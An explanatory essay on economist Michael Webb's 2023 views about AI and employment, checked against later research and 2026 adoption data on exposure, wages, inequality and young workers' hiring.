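# Michael Webb on AI, wages, inequality and whether people keep their jobs

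## Who Michael Webb is and what his research measured

Michael Webb is an economist who studies how new technologies change the work people do. In August 2023 he gave an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, and Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues (2023) published the transcript as *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*. Webb argued that AI will change which jobs people do without ending the demand for human work, and that the change will come slowly enough for societies to manage. Some other economists expect advanced AI to push down wages or shrink the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. Webb came to the question by measuring, before ChatGPT existed, which jobs overlap most with what AI can do.

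He did that work at Stanford, where he began a PhD in economics in 2014 and soon focused all his research on AI. He spent several years as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then became a senior aide to the British politician Rishi Sunak, working on the economic response to COVID-19, AI policy, the science budget and visas for skilled workers. By the time of the interview he was starting Quantum Leap, an organisation meant to help people gain expertise much faster. He also co-authored *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a paper on research productivity which found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

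Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that in 2017 he asked researchers at DeepMind when an algorithm would be able to write an undergraduate essay on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who had given him his hardest week as a student. They all guessed around the 2040s. A few years later, Webb typed his old essay title into a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and got back a passable essay. He concluded that he could badly underestimate the pace of AI.

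Webb expects change to be gradual because firms, professions and governments take time to adopt a technology, not because he thinks the models are weak. By 2023 he already thought language models were better than the average human at nearly any task with text as its input and output. Rapid progress in the models since then does not by itself refute his view, though evidence on how fast employers adopt them, and on what happens to their staff, could.

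He also limited his forecast to the economy, and asked listeners to set aside a war between America and China, another pandemic and an AI takeover. He called himself "quite pessimistic" about whether democracy will survive and whether that war will come. The survival of democracy matters to his economic forecast too, because he said his optimism about the economy depends on democracies. He trusts people, acting through their governments, to slow things down to a manageable speed. Rodriguez warned that anything they said about a world in which AI can do most tasks would be "even more speculative", and Webb asked only to emphasise that warning.

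These views date from 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), a compilation of advice from former guests, includes a segment of Webb on career planning, but the segment apparently comes from the same interview and doesn't indicate a newer view on jobs.

### Turning patents into a measure of exposure

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks. An acute care nurse's tasks include setting up and monitoring a ventilator, and a kindergarten teacher's include getting parent volunteers to join in children's play. Exposure is how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what a technology can do. In *AI and Jobs* (2025), researchers at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, say that the more of an occupation's tasks AI can perform, the more exposed its workers are.

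A job can be exposed to AI without being lost. Software that drafts contracts may take work away from a lawyer or let the lawyer serve more clients, and the exposure score is the same either way. The outcome depends largely on how much more legal work clients want once it gets cheaper, which the score does not measure.

Scoring exposure requires a judgement about what the technology can do. Earlier researchers had mostly made that judgement themselves, for instance by picking out the physical or mental abilities that a machine might replace. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019, revised January 2020), Webb used the text of patents instead. He reasoned that inventors have already thought about what is worth automating and are willing to pay to patent it, which he estimated costs $10,000 to $20,000 per filing. They also tend to file before anyone adopts the invention,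 so patents can show what a technology might do before it is in use. Because patents go back centuries, the same method works on older technologies whose effects economists can now observe.

An algorithm extracts verb-noun pairs from the titles of patents in a given technology. A patent for a way of diagnosing disease yields "diagnose disease". The algorithm then does the same with the task descriptions in O\*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. One of a doctor's tasks is to interpret tests to diagnose a patient's condition, which yields "diagnose condition". The method groups nouns by meaning, so "disease" and "condition" count as a match, and the doctor's task is counted as exposed to AI. Pairs that appear often in the patents add more to the score than rare ones. An occupation's exposure is the average over all its tasks.

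For AI, Webb drew 8,000 such pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. Common ones include "recognize, face", "detect, abnormality", "control, traffic" and "predict, prognosis". They give a fair picture of AI in the late 2010s, when people used the term for systems that perceive, control and predict, and hardly anyone was patenting machines that write.

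The Brookings commentators call the result objective and suggest that it probably predicts better than expert opinion because filing a patent costs money. That seems partly right, since the method keeps the researcher's hunches out of the scoring. But a patent records what an inventor hoped to sell, and plenty of patented inventions never find a buyer. Matching words also doesn't show whether a machine does a task well enough for anyone to hand the task over to it. Webb told Rodriguez that there are "plenty of bad things about patents" as a measure, and that one should hope different methods converge.

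### Checking the method against robots and software

In 2019 there was too little history of AI use for Webb to test his AI scores against, so he tested the method on industrial robots and software, using US data for 1980 to 2010. The individual scores looked sensible. Parking lot attendants scored high for exposure to software, and machines now largely do their work of recording number plates and issuing tickets. Barbers and podiatrists scored low.

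The statistical results were consistent with this. Webb compared an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure with one at the 75th, roughly a lightly exposed job with a heavily exposed one. Judging by the pattern across occupations, the job more exposed to robots ended the period with wages 8–14% lower than they would otherwise have been, and its share of employment was 9–18% lower. For software, wages were 2–6% lower and employment share was 7–11% lower.

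These are correlations. Webb compared occupations within the same industry, which removes the effect of anything that affected a whole industry, such as cheap imports that hurt everyone in furniture-making, but not of forces that affected only particular occupations within it. Over those thirty years, firms moved some kinds of work abroad and unions weakened more in some trades than in others, and either could have lowered wages in the jobs that robots can do. Causation may also run the other way, if inventors concentrate on jobs that employers were already trying to cut. The score measures patents, so a job counts as exposed even in a firm that never bought a robot. An occupation's share of employment can also fall while the number of people in it rises.

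The test does show that the scores are informative. Occupations rated as more exposed fared worse with both robots and software, two quite different technologies. Applying this result to AI, as Webb did when he projected its effect on wage inequality, requires the assumption, which he stated openly, that AI will substitute for workers in the long run as robots and software did.

In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to AI's causal effect. They used firms' historical links with the universities they hire from as an instrument, meaning a source of differences in AI use that should be unrelated to a firm's current performance. They found strong substitution at the level of tasks but only modest effects on overall employment. Demand for labour fell in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted AI became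 more productive, which raised their demand for labour and offset the loss. Webb's historical comparison between occupations would show the fall but could easily miss the offset.

### Which pay levels are exposed

Webb found that low-paid jobs are the most exposed to robots, and that this exposure falls steadily as pay rises. Middle-paid jobs are the most exposed to software, which agrees with other research on how computers affected middle-paid work. Exposure to AI rises with pay, peaks near the 90th percentile, then drops at the very top. In the interview Webb recalled the peak as the 88th percentile, and explained that lawyers and accountants are exposed while chief executives are much less so. He had already reported in a May 2019 draft that low-wage jobs were exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI.

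This is an average, and individual occupations vary. Among the most exposed to AI were clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and taxi dispatchers. The least exposed included animal caretakers, food preparation workers and mail carriers, but also college professors and performers. The patents Webb studied predate large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that power ChatGPT and its rivals, which may be why professors' low exposure looks odd to anyone who has used a chatbot. Webb said in 2023 that these models felt to him like a completely different thing from the AI he had studied.

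Webb told Rodriguez that the pay pattern survived the change of technology. A study led by OpenAI researchers included the equivalent graph for language models, he said, and it was "basically exactly the same".

The study is *GPTs are GPTs*, whose title puns on the name of OpenAI's models and the economists' term "general-purpose technologies". Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET and asked whether a language model could cut the time each takes a person by at least half, with no loss of quality. The ratings came from people and from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rather than from patents. A task was directly exposed if the chatbot alone could halve the time. It was indirectly exposed if the saving would need extra software built around the model, and their preferred score gives such tasks half weight. They say that exposure does not distinguish between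 helping workers and displacing them.

By that measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The human raters put only 3% of workers in the second group when they considered the chatbot alone, without additional software. These figures describe the models of early 2023, though the rating instructions referred to the GPT-3.5 generation.

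Eloundou and colleagues also find that exposure broadly rises with pay, although many low-paid occupations are highly exposed and some well-paid ones are not. They do not report a peak at any particular percentile of pay, but something close to Webb's dip at the top appears when they sort occupations into five bands by how much preparation the work requires. The share of workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed is zero in the lowest band, then about 6%, 11% and 35%, and it falls to 26% in the highest. Median pay rises through the bands, so the shape resembles Webb's, but the top band's median wage is about $81,000, far below a chief executive's. The two studies' results are similar, but "basically exactly the same" overstates the match.

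Other comparisons in *GPTs are GPTs* mostly support Webb's findings. Its scores tend to be high where older measures of exposure to robots are low, as his scores would suggest. Six earlier measures of exposure, including his, together with wages account for 60–72% of the variation in the new one. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the scores to 2024 employment data and also finds the least exposed jobs at the bottom of the pay scale, where much of the work is manual or personal service. However, Eloundou and colleagues note that a similar exercise for machine learning in general, by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, did not find that exposure rose with wages, so the pattern depends to some degree on which kind of AI the raters have in mind.

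The two sets of scores mostly disagree about individual occupations. Webb said the OpenAI-led study found interpreters, translators, journalists, poets, writers, mathematicians and court reporters most exposed, and none of these is among the top five he gave from his own paper. The OpenAI-led study also rates barbers as fairly exposed, because its scoring does not weigh how important each task is to the job. On its preferred score, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed only about 66% of the time. Webb called both sets of scores very noisy and said it was safer to trust the averages than the ranking of any one job. Researchers now looking for effects on employment are often similarly cautious. EIG, for example, ran its analysis on five different exposure measures and put more weight on the results because they agreed.

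## Why Webb expects automation to move jobs rather than end them

An occupation can lose pay and jobs without the economy as a whole running short of work. Webb expects there to be enough work mainly because automation makes things cheaper, people spend what they save, and the businesses they spend it with need staff. He also expects some automated occupations to grow and the whole process to take decades.

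### Spending the savings

Webb gave Rodriguez and colleagues an example he admitted was silly and accelerated. A household spends £400 a month on groceries. Overnight, machines take over all the farming, trucking and food processing, and the bill falls to £50. The people who did that work lose their jobs, but every household now has £350 a month to spend on something else.

Some people would eat in restaurants, where a chef rolls the pasta by hand, or replace a £10 meditation app with a therapist. Both take more human labour than a supermarket shop does. Others might work fewer hours and leave those hours for someone else to fill. If everyone tries to rent a better flat, however, rents rise and people pay more for the flats they already have. Webb conceded that this money goes to landlords, but said they spend it too. "The money that everyone's making has to go somewhere", he said, and historically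 it has gone to goods and services that need more labour. His argument depends on that pattern continuing, because the money could also go somewhere that employs few people.

Suppose all £350 used to be wages. If households now spend it on other things, and 60% of that spending pays for labour, £210 returns to workers in the first round and £140 goes to the owners of land, buildings and companies. If those owners spend the £140 as other households do, £84 of it pays wages, but if they bid for existing flats, almost none of it does until the sellers spend the proceeds. The £84 isn't all a gain for workers, because the food workers used to spend their wages too, and that spending helped pay other people's wages.

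Total wages can therefore fall while total spending stays the same. Households may still gain, since one that lost £140 in wages but paid £350 less for food would be £210 better off. But the £140 is an average, and former food workers lose their whole wage. They also may not be suited to work as therapists.

The example also assumes that sellers pass the savings on. Webb said elsewhere in the interview that a monopoly supplier of AI would charge more and keep more of the gains, and that three suppliers are not much better than one. In that case, part of the £350 would not reach the household.

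Webb also expects entrepreneurs to look for ways to employ the people automation displaces. If many graduates lose their jobs at once, anyone who finds a profitable use for their skills can hire them. This is plausible as long as people can still do valuable things that machines can't do more cheaply. In the grocery example they can, because the machines take over only food. Webb and Rodriguez were discussing the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

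### When an automated occupation grows

Sometimes the automated occupation itself gains jobs. Webb gave the example of bank tellers, which he credited to the economist James Bessen. Cash machines took over handing out money, so each branch needed fewer staff. Because branches were then cheaper to run, banks opened many more of them, and the total number of people working in branches went up. Bessen's own data show a smaller effect. Teller numbers held steady and even rose slightly as cash machines spread, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015).

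This result required a high elasticity of demand, meaning that the quantity people buy responds strongly to the price. Banks had to open many more branches when branches became cheaper, and each branch still had to need some tellers. Tellers and cash machines were complements, inputs that a business needs together, so a cheaper supply of one raises the value of the other.

Webb's 2020 paper on AI and the labour market contains a model of this with two levels. Tasks combine to make the output of an occupation, and the outputs of occupations combine to make the output of the economy. With two occupations, a standard way to write the upper level is

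Y = (X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is total output and X₁ and X₂ are what the two occupations produce. The number ρ, which is at most 1, measures how easily one occupation's output can stand in for the other's. If X₁ becomes 1% cheaper relative to X₂, buyers increase their use of X₁ relative to X₂ by about 1/(1 − ρ) per cent. For an occupation that makes up a small part of the economy, this is roughly the elasticity of demand for its output.

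The lower level combines tasks in a similar way. When tasks are strong complements, doing more of one is nearly useless without more of the others. Automating some tasks reduces the labour needed for each unit of the occupation's output, but it also lowers the price of that output, so buyers want more of it. In Webb's model, demand for the partly automated occupation rises only if ρ is above 0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity above 2.

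To illustrate that number with a simplified example, suppose a machine takes over a fifth of a teller's work at half the cost of the labour. The service now needs 20% less labour but is only 10% cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy about 23% more, and teller employment barely changes (0.8 × 1.23 ≈ 0.99). With an elasticity of 3, employment rises by about 10%, and with an elasticity of 1 it falls by about 11%. If the machine were free, an elasticity of 1 would be enough to keep employment level. The break-even point therefore depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker, so 0.5 shouldn't be treated as a constant.

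Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used similar reasoning in May 2026. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Employment then holds only if customers buy about ten times as much, and Amodei seems unsure that they will. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Amodei argued in June 2026 that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

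Webb said that when AI makes workers more productive, employers may keep them or cut jobs. If AI lets a salesperson bring in £50,000 instead of £10,000, he expects most chief executives to keep the sales team and take five times the revenue. If it makes nurses twice as productive in a care home owned by a private equity firm, he expects at least some managers to fire half the nurses and leave the quality of care unchanged. The sales example seems weaker than Webb suggests. One company can multiply its sales by taking customers from rivals, but when the rivals have the same software, the whole industry sells five times as much only if buyers want five times as much.

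Employers in the same industry may also use a technology differently. Webb recalled a British study of hotels in the 1980s, in which managers in Britain used computers to provide the same service with less skilled staff, while managers in Germany kept their staff and used computers to improve the service.

Teller numbers eventually fell. The number of US bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and then dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. In *Tellers*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 13% fewer by 2035, compared with 3% growth across all occupations. It attributes the decline to online banking, which reduces branch visits, and to newer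 machines that take over more of the teller's remaining tasks.

The cash machine replaced one task inside the branch, but the phone app replaced the visit itself, so tellers' other tasks lost much of their value too. The decline was more than a decade old when Webb told the story in 2023, and he didn't mention it. Bessen's finding is still a good example of how automation can support employment in an occupation, but it applied to one machine over one period, and the phone app later reversed the effect.

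Webb's results for 1980 to 2010 show that exposed occupations declined relative to others. The tellers' later history fits those results better than the version he told does. The results don't contradict his optimism about jobs overall, because they only compare occupations with each other. Total demand for labour could still have held steady or grown, for example if restaurants and clinics hired more people while banks employed fewer tellers.

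In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used patents and job tasks to separate technologies that save labour from those that augment it, and linked them to US administrative data on individual workers. Labour-saving technologies reduced the earnings of exposed workers in white-collar and blue-collar jobs and across age groups. Labour-augmenting technologies raised the total wages paid to the groups they affected, mainly by increasing employment. Even if Webb is right about total demand, workers in shrinking occupations may still be worse off.

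### How long adoption takes

A shift between occupations does less harm if it is slow enough for young people to avoid a shrinking trade and for older workers to stay until they retire. Webb's favourite example is American farming. By his figures, farms provided 90% of US jobs in 1790 and provide 1.7% today. He said the share fell at a nearly constant rate until about 1960, when he recalled it being 2% or 3%. The share therefore fell by about half a percentage point a year. If AI displaced 20% of workers in ten years, people would have to change occupations four times as fast as they left farming.

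A smooth trend over 170 years can still include many sudden job losses. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, many people will lose their jobs just when other employers have stopped hiring.

Webb also cited how long earlier technologies took to spread. He said economists usually date the arrival of electricity to 1894 and of information technology to 1971, and that each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption. Computers and software made up almost none of the US capital stock (the total value of equipment and other productive assets) in 1970, about 2% in 1990 and 8% in 2000.

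The telephone network took longer still. Automatic switching dates from 1892, but the number of human operators in the US didn't peak until 1920, when AT&T, which employed them, was the country's largest employer. Webb, who gave these figures partly from memory, thought the last manual switching job survived until around 1980. He attributed the delay partly to the large fixed cost of converting an exchange. Conversion replaced many operators in a city but perhaps only one at a rural exchange, so AT&T converted the cities first and left remote places until last. Operators also did more than connect calls, and the company had built many of its other procedures around them.

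Factories were slow to adopt electricity for a related reason. Steam power suited tall, narrow factories, while electric motors worked best in wide, single-storey ones, so getting the full benefit meant building a new factory. An owner whose steam-powered plant was still profitable had good reason to wait until it had paid for itself.

Webb expects some of this to apply to language models. Large companies are liable for mistakes and have brands to protect, so even an error rate of 0.1% may be too high for them. Doctors' and lawyers' professional bodies can block uses that threaten their members. Webb believed the British government had tried for years to get doctors to offer video consultations, and that it took COVID-19 to make them common. Teachers may resist software that replaces methods they spent years developing.

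Rapid progress can delay adoption. If a company has to pay to install a system and again to upgrade it, and expects a much better version next year, waiting can make sense. Waiting also lets the company learn from others' mistakes.

Webb also gave reasons why language models might spread faster than earlier technologies. They were useful for many things from the start, whereas people first bought personal computers largely to run a single spreadsheet program, VisiCalc. Developers pay the huge cost of training once, so even a one-person business can start using a model immediately and cheaply. Models can also rewrite the old software that has long made it expensive for companies to change systems. Webb mentioned an Australian bank that, as he recalled, spent more than a billion dollars upgrading its IT.

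He said that the cost of translating such a bank's old code had "now just disappeared". That was an exaggeration in 2023, and translation is only part of the expense. A bank also has to retrain its staff, he said, and make sure customers' money doesn't vanish from their accounts. Still, cheaper programming should speed up the adoption of other technologies as well as AI.

### Adoption by 2026

If even occasional use counts, AI has spread far faster than electricity or computers did. The polling company Gallup found that 21% of US workers used AI in their jobs at least occasionally in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The share who used it at least a few times a year reached half in February 2026 (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). That was little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, compared with the 30 years Webb gives for the older technologies.

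But someone who asks a chatbot for help three times a year counts as a user in that poll, while a factory that adopted electricity had to install motors. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts AI use at 53% in August 2026, with 32% using it at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025) put the same figures at 45%, 23% and 10% a year earlier. So regular use is growing quickly, but from a much lower base than overall use.

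Surveys of businesses give lower numbers. The share of US businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the share has since reached 25%, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so figures from before then aren't directly comparable.

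The answer also depends on who is surveyed. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but 41% of individuals said they used generative AI (the kind that writes text or makes images) for work. The figures differ partly because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and because employees sometimes use AI when their employer hasn't formally adopted it.

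Most firms that use AI haven't reorganised much around it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26 to show that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two-thirds of users relied on it only to help with tasks. Gallup found that in organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

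There is a similar gap between reported productivity and profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. Only 37% credited it with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, and about 6% reported a large effect. These are managers' and employees' own estimates. Nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI, so AI use is far more common in the sample than among American businesses generally.

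In the McKinsey survey, about a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with AI coding tools. This supports Webb's view that AI weakens companies' dependence on outside software, which is one of his reasons for expecting faster adoption. However, about a fifth said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it. Webb anticipated this in 2023, when he said that access to models looked almost free but was expensive for the uses people would eventually want.

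So far, few firms report that AI has reduced their staff, and Bonney and colleagues put the share at 2%. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That total leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that employers leave empty when someone quits, which is how Webb expects much of the adjustment to happen. Goldman's broader estimate, as of June 2026, was a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

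These small losses fit Webb's prediction of gradual change, but they are weaker evidence that new demand will replace the jobs AI removes. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it. Employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers accounted for those two factors. This suggests that losses could grow as more firms move beyond occasional use, although the correlation doesn't prove that deeper adoption causes the cuts.

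## Who gains, who loses and what Webb would have governments do

The jobs most exposed to AI are well paid, so if job losses grow as firms adopt AI more deeply, the losses may affect better-paid people than earlier automation did. In his 2020 paper, Webb estimated how this would change the 90:10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th.

He assumed that exposure to AI will affect wages as exposure to earlier technologies did. The ratio falls by 4% if he uses the wage effect he measured for software, and by 9% if he uses the one for robots, because wages dropped further in jobs exposed to robots. The gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles widens, since the best-paid people are less exposed than those just below them.

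The ratio can fall without poorer people gaining. Suppose the wage at the 90th percentile is £100,000 and the wage at the 10th is £20,000, a ratio of 5. The ratio would fall 9%, to 4.55, if the higher wage dropped to £91,000 and the lower one stayed the same. Low-paid workers could even lose if accountants who can't find accounting work start competing for their jobs.

The projection also covers only wages. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper, point out that AI can raise the returns on capital, which go to people who already own it. In their model, the effect on wealth inequality is especially large when firms choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing expensive workers saves the most money. So the pay gap between a lawyer and a cleaner could narrow while the wealth gap between shareholders and everyone else grows.

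Politics may stop the projection from coming true. Webb told Rodriguez and colleagues that many of the most exposed jobs are also the most regulated, and that doctors, lawyers and accountants can "pull up the drawbridge". If they succeed, clients will keep paying them as much as before. Well-paid people without a powerful professional body, such as software developers, would have less protection. Webb advised listeners who wanted a stable career to choose a profession with a strong union or professional body.

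He also described what might happen to family doctors without those barriers. If software diagnosed and prescribed better than they did, they would need much less training, and more of the job would be empathy and physical examination. Plenty of people can provide empathy, so the job would pay less. Patients would get cheaper care and more people could enter the profession, but existing doctors would lose out.

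### Beginners and experts in the same job

AI may also change who does well within an occupation. Webb's favourite early evidence came from a company whose agents answer customers' technical questions by text chat. Software built on a language model suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 agents, comparing those who had the tool with those who didn't have it yet. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents and close to zero for the best.

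Webb explained this with the idea of a performance ceiling. A support agent can't do better than solve the customer's problem, and the best agents already do that most of the time. The software mostly suggests what the best agents would have written anyway, but it brings weaker agents closer to their level.

He expected writing to have a higher ceiling, since someone can keep improving a press release for a long time. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own lines of work and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18%.

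Webb recalled that people who rated themselves good writers gained about as much as those who didn't, which fits his idea. But Noy and Zhang also had everyone do a first task without ChatGPT, and people who scored poorly on it gained more from the tool. Those scores measure ability better than self-ratings do, and they make the writing result look more like the customer-support one than Webb suggested.

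He refused to generalise from either study, and said he was "very sceptical" that AI would help the less skilled more in every task. In one of his examples, AI helps the more skilled worker more. A senior software developer designs a system and needs ten people to write the code. If a model can write that code, the senior developer becomes far more productive and no longer needs the ten people.

Both studies measured the output of people who already had work to do, so they can't show whether an employer whose beginners produce more will hire more of them or manage with fewer. In October 2025, *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) still listed the link between these productivity results and employment as a subject for further research.

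Payroll data now suggest that the senior developer's case is the better guide in some jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where they use it to complement their own work. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell where automation was more common, while employment of workers over 40 grew faster where complementary use was more common. An AI assistant can therefore help beginners who have a job even as employers hire fewer beginners.

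### Young people who don't get in

Webb expects employers to cut staff mainly through natural wastage, leaving posts empty when people quit or retire. His example was McDonald's, where he said half of new staff leave within six months. If the company automated its restaurants, it could stop hiring and would lose most of its staff within a year without firing anyone.

Webb had seen the same pattern in British manufacturing between 1990 and 2010. As he remembered the figures, the number of 25-year-olds in the industry fell by 90% while the number of 55-year-olds rose. Older workers stayed where their skills were useful, and young people chose other work. Webb thought this was a sensible way for an industry to shrink. He wasn't very worried about young people, at least in cities with many employers: "if you're young in a city, you're kind of fine".

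Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's payroll records, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month, allow a partial test. They show no widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the rest rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

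The gap comes from hiring. Young workers' rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas widespread dismissals would have had the opposite effect. This is very close to the mechanism Webb described.

It is less clear that the people who didn't get into exposed jobs are fine. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. But employment grew in every older age group, and the totals don't show whether someone who would have become a programmer found work that pays as well. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, attributes the fall in exposed jobs mainly to fewer young people moving straight into employment from outside the workforce, and less to layoffs or unemployed people's difficulty in finding work. Some of the missing entrants may have stayed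 in education, which could help them later or only postpone the problem.

It is also unclear whether young people are avoiding these jobs or employers are hiring fewer beginners. In Webb's account, young people see that a trade is declining and avoid it. He thought this might have happened in radiology, where talk of automation put people off before the machines were ready and contributed to a shortage. If that were the main cause here, starting pay should be rising as employers compete for scarce applicants, whereas it should be under downward pressure if employers want fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has come through employment rather than base pay, so pay doesn't settle the question.

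Law firms and software companies will probably still want senior staff in 2045, whereas a shrinking factory needs few people to replace its 55-year-olds. Senior staff usually learn by doing junior work, but each firm saves money by not training beginners and may hope that another firm will train them.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. They find a shortfall for young workers of about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed. It falls to 9 points once they account for the share of people in each occupation with a degree. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it is about 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education could be a rival explanation, or part of how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind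 of knowledge people learn from books. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data do.

However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer jobs. AI seems likely to be part of the cause, but the 19% isn't an estimate of AI's effect.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Chandar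 describes a British study that found entry-level hiring fell markedly at exposed firms, and a Danish one that found no difference between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't.

"Kind of fine" therefore seems too confident for young people who trained for exposed office jobs, even if most of them find work. Living in a city doesn't always protect people enough either. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues cite the sociologist William Julius Wilson's account of how the decline of manufacturing spread poverty in American cities. They ask whether people who switch occupations because of AI will end up with lower wages or worse prospects, but there isn't yet much evidence either way.

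### Older workers in one-employer towns

Webb's worst case is someone in their forties or fifties who has a well-paid union job in a town with one large employer. When the employer leaves, there is no comparable job nearby. Moving is hard because the children are settled in school and the family's house has lost most of its value, so selling it wouldn't pay for one in a city. Webb said that people tend to find other work after big plant closures, but often at wages about 25% lower, and that the loss lasts. For someone earning £40,000 with 15 years left to work, a 25% cut would add up to £150,000 in lost pay before tax.

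He had a hunch, which he hadn't looked into carefully, that AI would produce fewer such cases because language models automate cognitive work, which is concentrated in cities. He mentioned call centres in remote places as an exception. The hunch is plausible, but age can hold people back in a city too. A 55-year-old claims handler may live near hundreds of employers and still find none that will match her old salary.

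Exposure scores can't identify the people most at risk, because a highly exposed lawyer with savings may be safer than a less exposed clerk without any. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) that also considers which groups and places are likely to adapt if jobs disappear. Fintech News reports that many highly exposed workers are well placed to change jobs, but some would struggle to find comparable ones.

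### Waiting for wages to catch up

Even if workers as a group eventually gain, they may wait a long time. Webb's example was "Engels' pause", a term the economic historian Robert Allen named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gains went to owners of capital. After 1840, wages grew quickly and workers caught up.

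According to Rodriguez and colleagues, Webb explains that when a major new technology arrives, firms need a lot of money to buy machines and reorganise production. Capital is scarce and the returns are high, so its owners take most of the gains. Eventually firms finish most of that investment and capital becomes less scarce. By then entrepreneurs have also found ways to make workers more productive alongside the machines, and wages rise.

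Webb estimated that wages in Britain took 50 to 100 years to catch up during the Industrial Revolution, so someone who started work in a cotton mill in 1790 could have died before that happened. He said he wouldn't be surprised to see something similar with AI, perhaps at a faster pace. AI could therefore turn out well in the long run and still be bad for everyone working today.

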